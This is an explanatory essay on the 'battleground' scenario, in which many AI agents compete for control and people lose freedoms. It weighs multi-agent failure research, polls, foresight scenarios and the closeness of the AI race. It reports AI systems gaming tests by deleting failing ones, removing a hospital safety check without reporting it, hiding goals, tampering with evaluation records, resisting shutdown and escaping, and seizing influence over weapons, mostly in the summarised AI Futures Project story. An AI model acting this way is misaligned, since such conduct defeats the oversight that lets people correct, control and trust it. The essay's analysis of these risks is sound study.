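# AI agents competing for control: the battleground scenario, its threat to human freedom, and the evidence

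## What the battleground scenario claims

The battleground scenario describes a possible future in which many capable AI agents compete for control of resources and institutions, and people lose freedoms as a result. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, spending money or sending messages. A system that compares train fares, pays with its user's card and rebooks when the train is late is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only suggests a train is not. The fear is that many such agents, working for different people and companies, will interfere with one another, and that some will gain more influence than anybody wanted them to have.

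### Agents, principals and misalignment

In computing, "agent" can mean anything from software that regulates a heating system to software that drives a car, as Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word only for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear.

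An agent's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or principals did not intend and would reject. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to make a program pass all its tests, and the agent might delete the tests that fail. The program would then pass every remaining test, but the programmer would be worse off than before.

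An agent aligned with its principal can still harm other people. If two families each send an agent to rent the same flat, both agents may serve their families faithfully and still end up in a bidding war. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict when the principals want incompatible things.

Agents meet because people put them to work in the same places. A software company may have one agent writing new features, another fixing bugs and a third running tests, all in the same source code, so each agent's edits change what the others find. In a market, each agent's offers give the others information. On a network, agents read each other's messages and use the same servers. Darius and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a computer system composed of several interacting intelligent agents, and list power management,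 stock trading and holiday booking among its uses.

Hammond and colleagues wrote that, by early 2025, groups of advanced agents were trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. They expected such groups to spread because an agent that acts and adapts by itself has a competitive edge over a system that waits for a human. As people deploy more agents, those agents will have to deal with one another more often.

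### The argument in five premises

Written out as an argument, the scenario rests on five premises:

1. Many capable agents act at once, and none dominates.
2. Many of them seek power.
3. Their dealings go badly for people, through conflict or through collusion.
4. People lose freedoms as a result.
5. Law, oversight and rival AIs do not prevent this in time.

All five have to hold, so the scenario can be no likelier than the least likely of them.

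The battleground scenario requires agents with separate aims and a lasting balance of strength between them, so that no agent or alliance can overrule the rest. Such a world is usually called multipolar. Running many agents is relatively easy because software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of running copies. But those copies may not count as separate parties. If a million copies of one model all work toward the same end, they amount to one very large agent, and a world with a single such bloc does not fit the scenario.

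Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, through resources, position or influence. An agent seeks power when it acts to gain or keep more of it than its task calls for. If a shop owner told an agent to reduce the bill for online storage, the agent would be doing its job by cancelling unused accounts, but it would be seeking power if it also obtained the password to the shop's bank account in case it proved useful. Power-seeking doesn't require malice. Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no existing software agent set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers, but an agent can seek power while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

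Open-ended tasks are harder to judge. If the owner asks for as much profit as possible, reasonable people could disagree about whether an agent that buys up every neighbouring shop has overstepped. If the owner explicitly orders it to corner the market, the agent is only doing its task, and the owner is the person to worry about.

Competition between agents does not in itself harm people, and it often helps them. When two agents undercut each other for a delivery contract, the customer pays less. In the scenario, the agents' dealings go badly only if their competition harms people, or if they stop competing and cooperate at people's expense. Checking each agent separately would not settle whether this is happening. Darius and colleagues stress that even if every component behaves well, the system as a whole is not guaranteed to have a good effect.

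People can also be harmed without losing their freedom. A driver who overpays for petrol is poorer, but can still take the bus, complain to a regulator or vote for stricter rules. The scenario requires something worse, such as people being able to get credit, housing or a hearing only on terms that competing systems set and nobody can contest. How much rivalry it would take to cause a loss of freedom depends partly on what freedom means, which philosophers dispute.

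The argument's remaining premise is that all defences against a dangerous agent fail, or work too late to reverse the loss. Courts, regulators and the engineers who monitor the agent can act against it. Other AIs may help too, since an agent that stands to lose from a rival's power grab has a reason to resist or report it. The balance of strength that makes a battleground possible might therefore also keep any one agent in check.

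### Three neighbouring fears

People who worry about AI and control often have a different story in mind. A national electricity grid shows how the stories differ.

In a takeover by one AI, a power-seeking system outgrows all the others until it has no serious rivals. It gains control of the grid, then of every agent and official that could have switched it off, which leaves nobody else with anything to bargain with.

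People could use AI to seize power even if no agent were misaligned. For example, a minister could order loyal agents to cut the electricity to cities that voted for the opposition, and the agents would comply where human engineers might refuse.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence because AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI trying to take over. For example, a grid company could replace its engineers with AI because AI is cheaper, then its traders, and eventually its managers. After some years, nobody at the company would understand the grid well enough to overrule the software, even though no agent had tried to bring that about.

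In the battleground version, generators, traders and large consumers all run their own agents. The agents tie up transmission capacity, hoard contracts and press the regulator for favourable rules, partly because the others do. Households end up with rationed electricity on terms no official can change, and there is no single agent to blame or switch off.

One of these scenarios can lead to another. A contest between agents may end with one winner, and an ambitious minister may start such a contest. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. For example, spreading powerful AI among many owners is a natural defence against a single all-powerful system, but it also creates the comparable rivals that a battleground requires.

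### How groups of agents fail

The claim that dealings between agents could go badly has the most developed research behind it. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, provided everybody uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The trained models failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, blocking the vehicle that both were trying to let through,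 compared with 2 of 40 without the training. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and better communication between agents would remove much of the problem, except where they have no time to communicate.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that some of them could have improved on without making any of the others worse off. This definition covers overfishing as well as lawsuits and wars. Their everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everybody had one, the restaurants would look fully booked all week and be half empty in the evening. Diners would then be worse off than if all the assistants had held back. None of these assistants is misaligned,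 since each does exactly what its user wants.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or defeats the purpose for which the agents were kept separate. From 2017, many German filling stations adopted software that adjusted petrol prices according to past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised the stations' margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with more than one seller, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude. This can happen without developers intending it, because a program that learns from its own profits can settle on high prices, which are profitable as long as its competitor keeps prices high too. These programs were far simpler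 than today's AI agents.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise when the agents' goals clash with what people want from the system, and which may get worse as agents become more capable. This is one reason to base the battleground argument on conflict and collusion and to treat miscoordination mostly as a source of accidents.

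Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, meaning conditions that make the failures more likely:

- information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which invites bluffing and failed bargains;
- network effects: a small change in a few agents or in their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training, or the choices of the people who deploy and use agents, favours agents with undesirable traits;
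- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, and so miss deals that would benefit them all;
- emergent agency: a group of harmless systems acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack and new weak points.

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. Selection pressures matter most for the claim that many agents will seek power, while information, commitment and trust largely determine whether rivals settle or fight.

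Hammond and colleagues do not forecast the battleground scenario. They deliberately chose examples of modest scale over catastrophes, and they say that they almost entirely leave out the benefits that groups of agents could bring. They come near the scenario when they discuss common resources, from roads to communication networks. They warn that without some way of governing the agents that use or manage these resources, the resources could soon run out or become accessible only to a few powerful actors.

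### How many people share the fear

Fear of AI in general is widespread. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a survey reported in June 2026. Just over a third of respondents placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry (GZERO Media, 2026). The most common worries included loss of human control over advanced AI, job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

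Public First also asked whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents, for society and for the next generation. In the United States, 31% expected AI to make society better and 40% expected it to make society worse (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). Two years earlier, 39% had expected it to make society better and 34% worse. Public First also asked which country leads in AI, whose models people trust and whether their data should stay in their own country (The Next Web, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*).

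None of the questions in these news reports concerned AI agents competing with one another. Someone who fears that AI will take control may be picturing a single runaway machine, excessive government surveillance or gradual dependence on AI. GZERO Media gives no figure even for this general fear. The survey is good evidence that many people worry about losing control to AI, but it doesn't measure how many of them worry about rival agents.

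Attitudes also vary widely by country. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of 37 countries that found more optimism than concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries.

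Questions in American polls from autumn 2026 were more directly about control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the US government keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

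Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. That 33% would presumably include anyone who fears a battleground of agents more than human misuse, along with anyone whose main fear is a single rogue system.

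## A detailed scenario: three AI systems compete for control

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a story of about 6,000 words in which rival AIs fight over the future and then divide it between them. The nonprofit is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which one fictional American company, OpenBrain, dominates AI development. The main changes in the newer story are that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it and that its most capable model, Agent-4, resists being shut down. In one ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 let itself be shut down.

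The authors kept the year 2027 to change as little as possible, and they think events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035. The main author considers the plot the most likely course of events. His colleagues Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo say only that it is plausible.

### From a close race to a bargain

In early 2027 OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs compete for customers and investors. The Chinese company DeepCent is six months behind until state hackers steal one of OpenBrain's models for it. None of the companies wants to slow down. NeuroMorph releases an agent that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software during an update to make the software run faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The agent had identified the risk of overdoses but did not report it. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%,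 while OpenBrain stays at 3%.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. It has developed long-term goals that conflict with its developers' goals, and it hides them. Because it expects the developers to find out, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent gives the copy to its own model, Deep-1, which is also misaligned and already runs most of the company's research. The two AIs merge their operations so thoroughly that neither can easily betray the other. DeepCent soon renames its much improved model Deep-2.

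A leaked memo then reveals OpenBrain's own suspicions about Agent-4. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge and keep Elaris's model, Elara-3, which is largely aligned. The US President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The government later transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

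Copies of Agent-4 survive abroad. In November, Agent-4 makes itself available for anyone to run and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the US shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance and offers to help them keep up. The US offers a share of its own computing power to countries that accept American inspections. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and begin to use Agent-4. As war looks more likely, many of these governments put it in charge of drones and missiles. Deep-2 gains similar influence over China's armed forces.

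Even then, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, a figure that is part of the plot and not a forecast. But Elara-3 has far more computing power and will soon outgrow them, so they cannot wait, and they try to push the crisis into war. In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. On Elara-3's advice, the US retaliates only against Iran's drones.

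Agent-4 and Deep-2 now approach Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the US and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are the weaker side but get the larger share because Elara-3 has more to fear from a war, and the side with more to fear usually concedes more. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

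A public arms-control treaty provides cover for the secret deal. At first, inspectors can check compliance only by crude means, so governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They also search for hidden data centres and laboratories, using surveillance that the scenario describes as "stifling, but bearable". During 2028, Consensus-1, a new AI that the three AIs designed together, takes over enforcement, and the data centres come back online. People become rich and settle other planets, but three-quarters of space is permanently closed to them.

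### Who decides at each turn

Over the course of the story, AIs take over most of the important decisions from people. During this shift, people often still have the formal authority to decide but can no longer check the advice they rely on.

| Turn in the story | Who decides | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Companies release risky agents | Executives, under pressure from competitors | Nothing yet |
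| Agent-4 and Deep-1 join forces | The two AIs | Which experiments DeepCent runs and how it protects its systems |
| The US shuts down Agent-4 | The President | How to test the models, since the AIs design and run the tests |
| Countries begin to host Agent-4 | Their governments, after Agent-4 has lobbied them | In many of these countries, what weapons aim at |
| The US limits its retaliation | American leaders, whom Elara-3 has talked out of ignoring the threats | Little formally, though the strategy is Elara-3's |
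| The AIs divide space | The three AIs, with the White House agreeing afterwards | The terms, which other governments never learn |
| The treaty takes lasting effect | Consensus-1 | How most of the world's AI chips may be used |

The White House gets to approve the bargain, but only after the AIs have settled the terms, and its main alternative is war. Other governments sign a treaty without knowing its real purpose. Deep-2 and Agent-4 later abandon the authoritarian governments that signed, and these fall to a US-led world government. Most people still end up safe and prosperous. They may also be less free, depending on whether freedom means being left alone or having no master.

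The competition lasts little more than a year. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, no rival can challenge it, which leaves it as the only enforcer.

### What the plot depends on

**Fast progress.** Agent-4 and Deep-2 force a crisis in December because they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. Assuming slower progress wouldn't clearly make the outcome safer. It would give governments time to prepare inspections and better safeguards, but it could also give the misaligned AIs more time. The main author believes that if Elara-3 had taken longer to pass them, they would have found some field in which attacking is easier than defending and taken over.

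**A narrow race.** If OpenBrain were far ahead, the US would have no Elara-3 to examine or replace Agent-4, and shutting Agent-4 down would give China the lead. Current conditions support this assumption more than the others. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that the leading systems are closely matched, and that models anyone can download reach the level of the best closed ones after about three months.

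The scenario assumes that the three AIs differ in alignment. If all three were misaligned, nobody in the negotiations would represent people. If all were instead aligned with their developers, Agent-4 would have no reason to escape, and the main danger would be a war between states armed with AI. The main author acknowledges that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his team.

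**Strong persuasion.** Agent-4 wins over more than a dozen governments even though the US published evidence against it, and Deep-2 persuades Chinese experts to doubt the same evidence. Without this persuasion, Agent-4 would be a fugitive program with little computing power and few weapons, and Elara-3 would have much less reason to give it a quarter of space.

**An alert government.** The hospital deaths prepare the public and Congress to take the leaked memo seriously. One reader doubted that four deaths would be enough and guessed that it would take about 10,000. If the government had ignored the memo, Agent-4 could have stayed at OpenBrain and shaped its successors to share its goals, as it had planned. That would have been much closer to a takeover by one AI than to a battleground.

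These assumptions are easier to believe separately than together. The story shows one way a contest between AIs could develop, but the detail does not make it more likely.

### What the authors and their readers made of it

The main author concludes that a close race has mixed effects. Companies spend less on safety for fear of falling behind, but they also release powerful models sooner, which lets the public see what AI can do and demand controls. Having more companies also leads to a greater variety of AIs, which raises the chance that at least one is aligned, but also the chance that at least one is not.

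He thinks an aligned AI has the advantage of being able to tell the truth about itself and count on human help, while a misaligned AI can do harm without asking permission. For example, Agent-4 secretly strengthens criminal gangs so that police forces will want its services. He also thinks that good and bad traits tend to reproduce themselves. An honest model helps its developers notice when something is going wrong, which makes its successor more likely to be honest, whereas governments that take advice from Agent-4 make steadily worse decisions.

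Finally, he concludes that rivals can cooperate only if they can make believable promises. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can rely on each other as long as neither could win alone. The later deal needs Consensus-1 because otherwise any of the three might break it once it became strong enough. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, but neither worked. He does not know whether this reflects something real or the limits of his imagination. He also let the treaty hold largely because that was easier to model than the alternative, in which the AIs attempt a takeover and world war follows. The peaceful ending is therefore weak evidence that real rivals would settle.

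Kokotajlo found the plot a little too fast and too optimistic, although he has often seen similar turns in the project's role-playing exercises. He thought the US might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

One reader asked a more basic question about how the AIs come to own anything. At the start of the story, companies own the chips and grow by attracting customers and investors. By the end, AIs hold rights to whole regions of space. The reader asked when control passes from the companies to the AIs, and how the AIs would grow after that. Another reader replied that owning something means being able to direct its use and keep others away from it, so control passes when an AI has enough military force on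 its side.

That answer suits Agent-4, whose influence over weapons gives it bargaining power, but it is less helpful for a contest over markets and institutions. Until an agent has force behind it, a company can switch off its servers and a court can freeze its accounts. An agent might still gain a lot of influence by managing people's property, but it would keep that influence only as long as those people, or the law, allowed it.

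Other readers, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, doubted the bargain. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 must prove to Elara-3 that they have dangerous weapons while hiding those weapons from everyone else. The same reader asked why other countries would trust a treaty in which the US suddenly gave up its advantage. Another argued that officials could never audit Consensus-1 and would merely approve whatever it decided. A third expected the scenario to include a war over chip factories, since states might well destroy them to hold back a rival.

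### Contenders or tools in other foresight work

Government planners also write scenarios about AI, but agents seldom compete for control in them. *Foresight on AI*, by the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, describes four futures with agents as assistants, companions and workplace tools. The harm comes from careless use and from the companies behind the agents, which may quietly put their own interests before the user's. In one comic strip, an assistant gives away its owner's biometric data in exchange for a pizza coupon. In another, a woman applies for 22 flats and is instantly rejected because the landlords share an automated system that has marked her down for late-night visitors. She loses some control over where she can live, even though no agent has sought power.

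The Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 come closer to the battleground. They include no estimates of likelihood and deliberately leave out any response by the UK government. In "Take-Off", the leading AI conceals its goals, resists human control and runs critical systems, while people approve recommendations they barely understand. Its main rivals for power are people, not other AIs. In "Open Frontier", many companies have comparable models, and operators occasionally lose control of them. Some of these rogue systems gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they are only one of many hazards. In "Transformation Economy", systems mostly do what their operators intend, and people lose influence simply because they overrule the systems less and less often.

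The closest match is *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. It has five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Arms race", AI is a weapon of the US and China, even when automated systems launch strikes within seconds. In "Diplomacy", a model called Nova escapes while following a user's order to make quick profits. Its copies collect about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before its developer and the authorities shut them down.

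In one ending of "Take-off", by contrast, the AIs themselves compete for control. Most of them are misaligned, but in different ways, and they negotiate in secret for months because each fears mutual destruction. They then build a joint successor to pursue a weighted compromise between their goals, much as the three AIs in the other story build Consensus-1. People fare far worse in this ending, keeping only a set of protected zones, about as large as North America in total, which they may never leave.

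The two stories do not independently support each other, because Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios, and one of the Centre's authors later commented on the AI Futures Project's story. The idea that rival AIs would settle their differences by building a common successor may have spread from one small group of writers.

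## Many rivals or one winner

In the AI Futures Project's story, the competition lasts little more than a year. If real competition ended that quickly, a battleground would hardly have time to develop. The first premise, that many capable agents act at once and none dominates, must hold long enough for their rivalry to cause harm.

### One decision-maker or several

The usual word for the alternative is "singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major matters such as taxes and who holds which territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that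 he would count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to accept the same values, even if nobody gave orders.

Bostrom mentions a multipolar world only in passing, describing it as one where opposing agencies have significant powers. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), describes such a world much as the battleground scenario does, with a balance of strength that lasts for a significant time but not forever.

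The two worlds differ in whether one authority can overrule all the others, not in how many agents they contain. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world government that let a million trading agents compete but could shut down any of them would still be a singleton. Two AIs would be enough for a multipolar world if neither could overrule the other.

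Either arrangement could turn out well or badly. Bostrom says a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to, such as arms races. But he warns that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, because no neighbour is left to intervene, take in refugees or set a better example.

Wu concludes that several AIs would be safer for people than one. If one AI tried to exterminate humanity, others might resist because they expected their rivals to gain more from it than they would. An AI that made a terrible mistake would also have limited reach. But Wu is comparing this with rule by a single AI, and much of the comparison concerns survival. People could survive among rival AIs and still have very little freedom.

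### How a lead could grow or shrink

The case for one winner rests on AI's ability to help build better AI. A company with the best model can use it to develop the next one faster, and that model then speeds up the work further. If rivals have only weaker models to help them, they fall further behind each time.

Wu sets out several arguments from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Large human organisations waste effort and leak secrets because their members have their own interests. An AI whose parts all served one goal would have less of either problem. A rival that learned its methods would still need time to adopt them. If the AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, it might lack the doubts and internal quarrels that can hold a human government back.

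Money and computing power could widen the gap too. A company with a better model can charge more for it, buy more chips and run more copies of the model as researchers. It can also keep its best tools from competitors. According to an opinion piece in the newsletter The Batch, *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, Anthropic at first secretly weakened the answers that its model Claude Fable 5 gave to people working on language models. After a backlash, the company agreed to tell users when it did this, but it still withheld the model's newest abilities from AI researchers. Anthropic said the reason was safety, but such a rule also slows down competitors who rely on the leader's model.

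Rivals could form a singleton by merging, without any of them winning, as when the rival AIs in the AI Futures Project's story build Consensus-1. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if people see it as the only way to solve problems such as arms races. He thinks a terrible war could hasten this, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he gives no date, so a long period of rivalry could come first.

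The case for many rivals rests largely on the idea that other projects can copy the leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises this case fairly before arguing against it. On this view, progress is continuous and spreads through trade and theft, so other projects are always only slightly weaker than the leader and can form coalitions against it. The historical precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which concentrated power in a few nations. Kokotajlo accepts that there were always at least a few, and that they kept one another in check.

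Wu adds that resisting domination is usually easier than achieving it. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. A rival AI would likewise have time to develop a defence while the leader turned a discovery into power. If advanced AI were also simple enough for a small team to build, some contenders could grow in secret, and the leader would not know to stop them.

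Publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it, makes imitation much easier. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, and its developer cannot switch those copies off.

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay about competition with China, predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Governments that believe this have a strong reason to build or steal their own system rather than depend on a foreign one. The belief that there can be only one winner may therefore keep several contenders in the race, at least until one of them gains that advantage.

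Some of Wu's other arguments are weaker. He estimates that AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player. He argues that such physical limits would slow a leader down, but they would also slow its competitors and would probably hurt the poorest of them most. More generally, Wu shows that a single winner isn't inevitable, but he doesn't show that rivalry would last.

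Expert opinion in 2022 leaned the same way as Wu. Specialists surveyed for *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) rated the likelihood and impact of 47 conditions that might shape the future of AI. They were confident of a world with many agents and less certain about one with a single powerful agent. The survey is too old to be much evidence about the current race.

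### What a lead is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every three months at every company. A company that is *L* months ahead is then 2^(*L*/3) times as capable as its rival. One month makes it about 1.26 times as capable, and six months make it 4 times as capable. The same delay matters much more when progress is fast:

| Capability doubles every | Ratio after a one-month lead | Ratio after a six-month lead |
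|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 |

The ratio between the two companies' capabilities stays the same if they improve at the same pace, and grows only if the leader improves faster. If the leader doubled its capability every two months and the follower every three, a ratio of 1.26 would grow to about 5 after one year and about 20 after two. If the follower stole the leader's newest model and had the chips to run it, the ratio would immediately fall to 1.

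The example treats capability as a single quantity, but a model can be ahead at programming and behind at persuasion. It also leaves out everything else a contender needs. A system four times as capable as its rivals still has to wait for a power station to be built or a court to rule, and a weaker rival may control missiles. No particular ratio marks the point where competition ends, and even a small lead could be decisive if it included one dangerous discovery, such as a way into every rival's computers.

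### How close the race is in late 2026

By public measures, the leading American companies are very close. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives Fable's score as 65. Astra's score works out to about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60.

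The order also depends on the test. Nine days later Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they found it poor at software engineering. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, five companies, one of them Chinese, each had a model that came first in at least one of its nine tests.

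The lead among AI developers changes hands often. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the record passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December and to Anthropic in June 2026. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 169 points, and Google had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, the leaders' three-point lead over Google is roughly six weeks. With capability doubling every three months, the leaders would be only about 1.4 times as capable as Google. But these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could have a much larger lead with an unreleased model.

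Open-weight models are further behind, but the gap depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Its later estimates for specific skills are longer, at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where it had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model's overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

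Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. That open model was not yet available to download, and the best ones that were available trailed by 26 points.

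The UK government's figure of about three months therefore looks too short for late 2026. Six months is a better guess, though the gap varies widely between skills. In the example above, a six-month gap would leave open models a quarter as capable as the leaders. Models that far behind would be poorly placed to challenge a leading company directly, but they may still be able to cause serious trouble for a bank or a city, since people there will often be defending themselves with older systems.

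Whether the leaders stay close depends heavily on how much AI research the AIs can do. They are already strong at well-defined parts of the work. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the scientific workflows in Artificial Analysis' index, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code that met the standards of a project's maintainers in 46% of attempts.

Epoch's staff also tried to automate their own jobs. They gave six models 11 realistic tasks, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that the models did best at tasks such as coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and again none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

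Epoch mostly studies AI and does not train frontier models, so its results are weak evidence of how much faster an AI company can work when its researchers choose the experiments and its models run them. If all the leading companies get a similar boost, they will stay close as they all speed up, but a six-week lead could matter far more than it does today if one company is first to hand the whole process to its models. The first premise fits the current race quite well, but nobody can infer from this year's rankings that it will hold after such a change.

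### What counts as one contender

Suppose that a thousand shops and a thousand suppliers use copies of the same American model to haggle over prices. There are 2,000 copies running, but only one model, one company behind it and one state that can give the company orders. There could be 2,000 contenders or just one, depending on which of these we count. While the copies haggle, each represents a different business. If the company changed the model to favour its own products, all 2,000 would serve the company instead.

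Experiments give some reason to think that copies of a model could act as one. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked groups of agents to build a computer game together. In an early version, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers told another group to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

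Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and the information they have received. Agents that are alike in all three tend to act alike, even when they could do almost anything, whereas people in the same position would vary much more. A million copies in the same situation might therefore all decide to hoard the same resource on the same day without communicating.

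But agents that act alike don't necessarily cooperate. In two other Anthropic tests, similarity made them compete less effectively instead. In the first, agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which cut their rewards. In the second, agents had to share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117.

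Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on models from different companies. Different instructions alone can bring agents into conflict. When researchers gave three copies of one model conflicting programming tasks on a shared computer, the copies sabotaged one another's work.

A shared aim doesn't always unite copies either. Copies that all want a certain law repealed can work together for that result, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, they want different outcomes, and a shortage of chips would set them against each other. Wu expects training to reinforce the aim of not being switched off, and thinks this similarity could leave many systems in a stalemate. Bostrom's convergence on shared values would instead turn them into a singleton. The conformity experiments don't show which outcome is more likely,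 because they tested the agents' habits and provide almost no evidence about their long-term aims.

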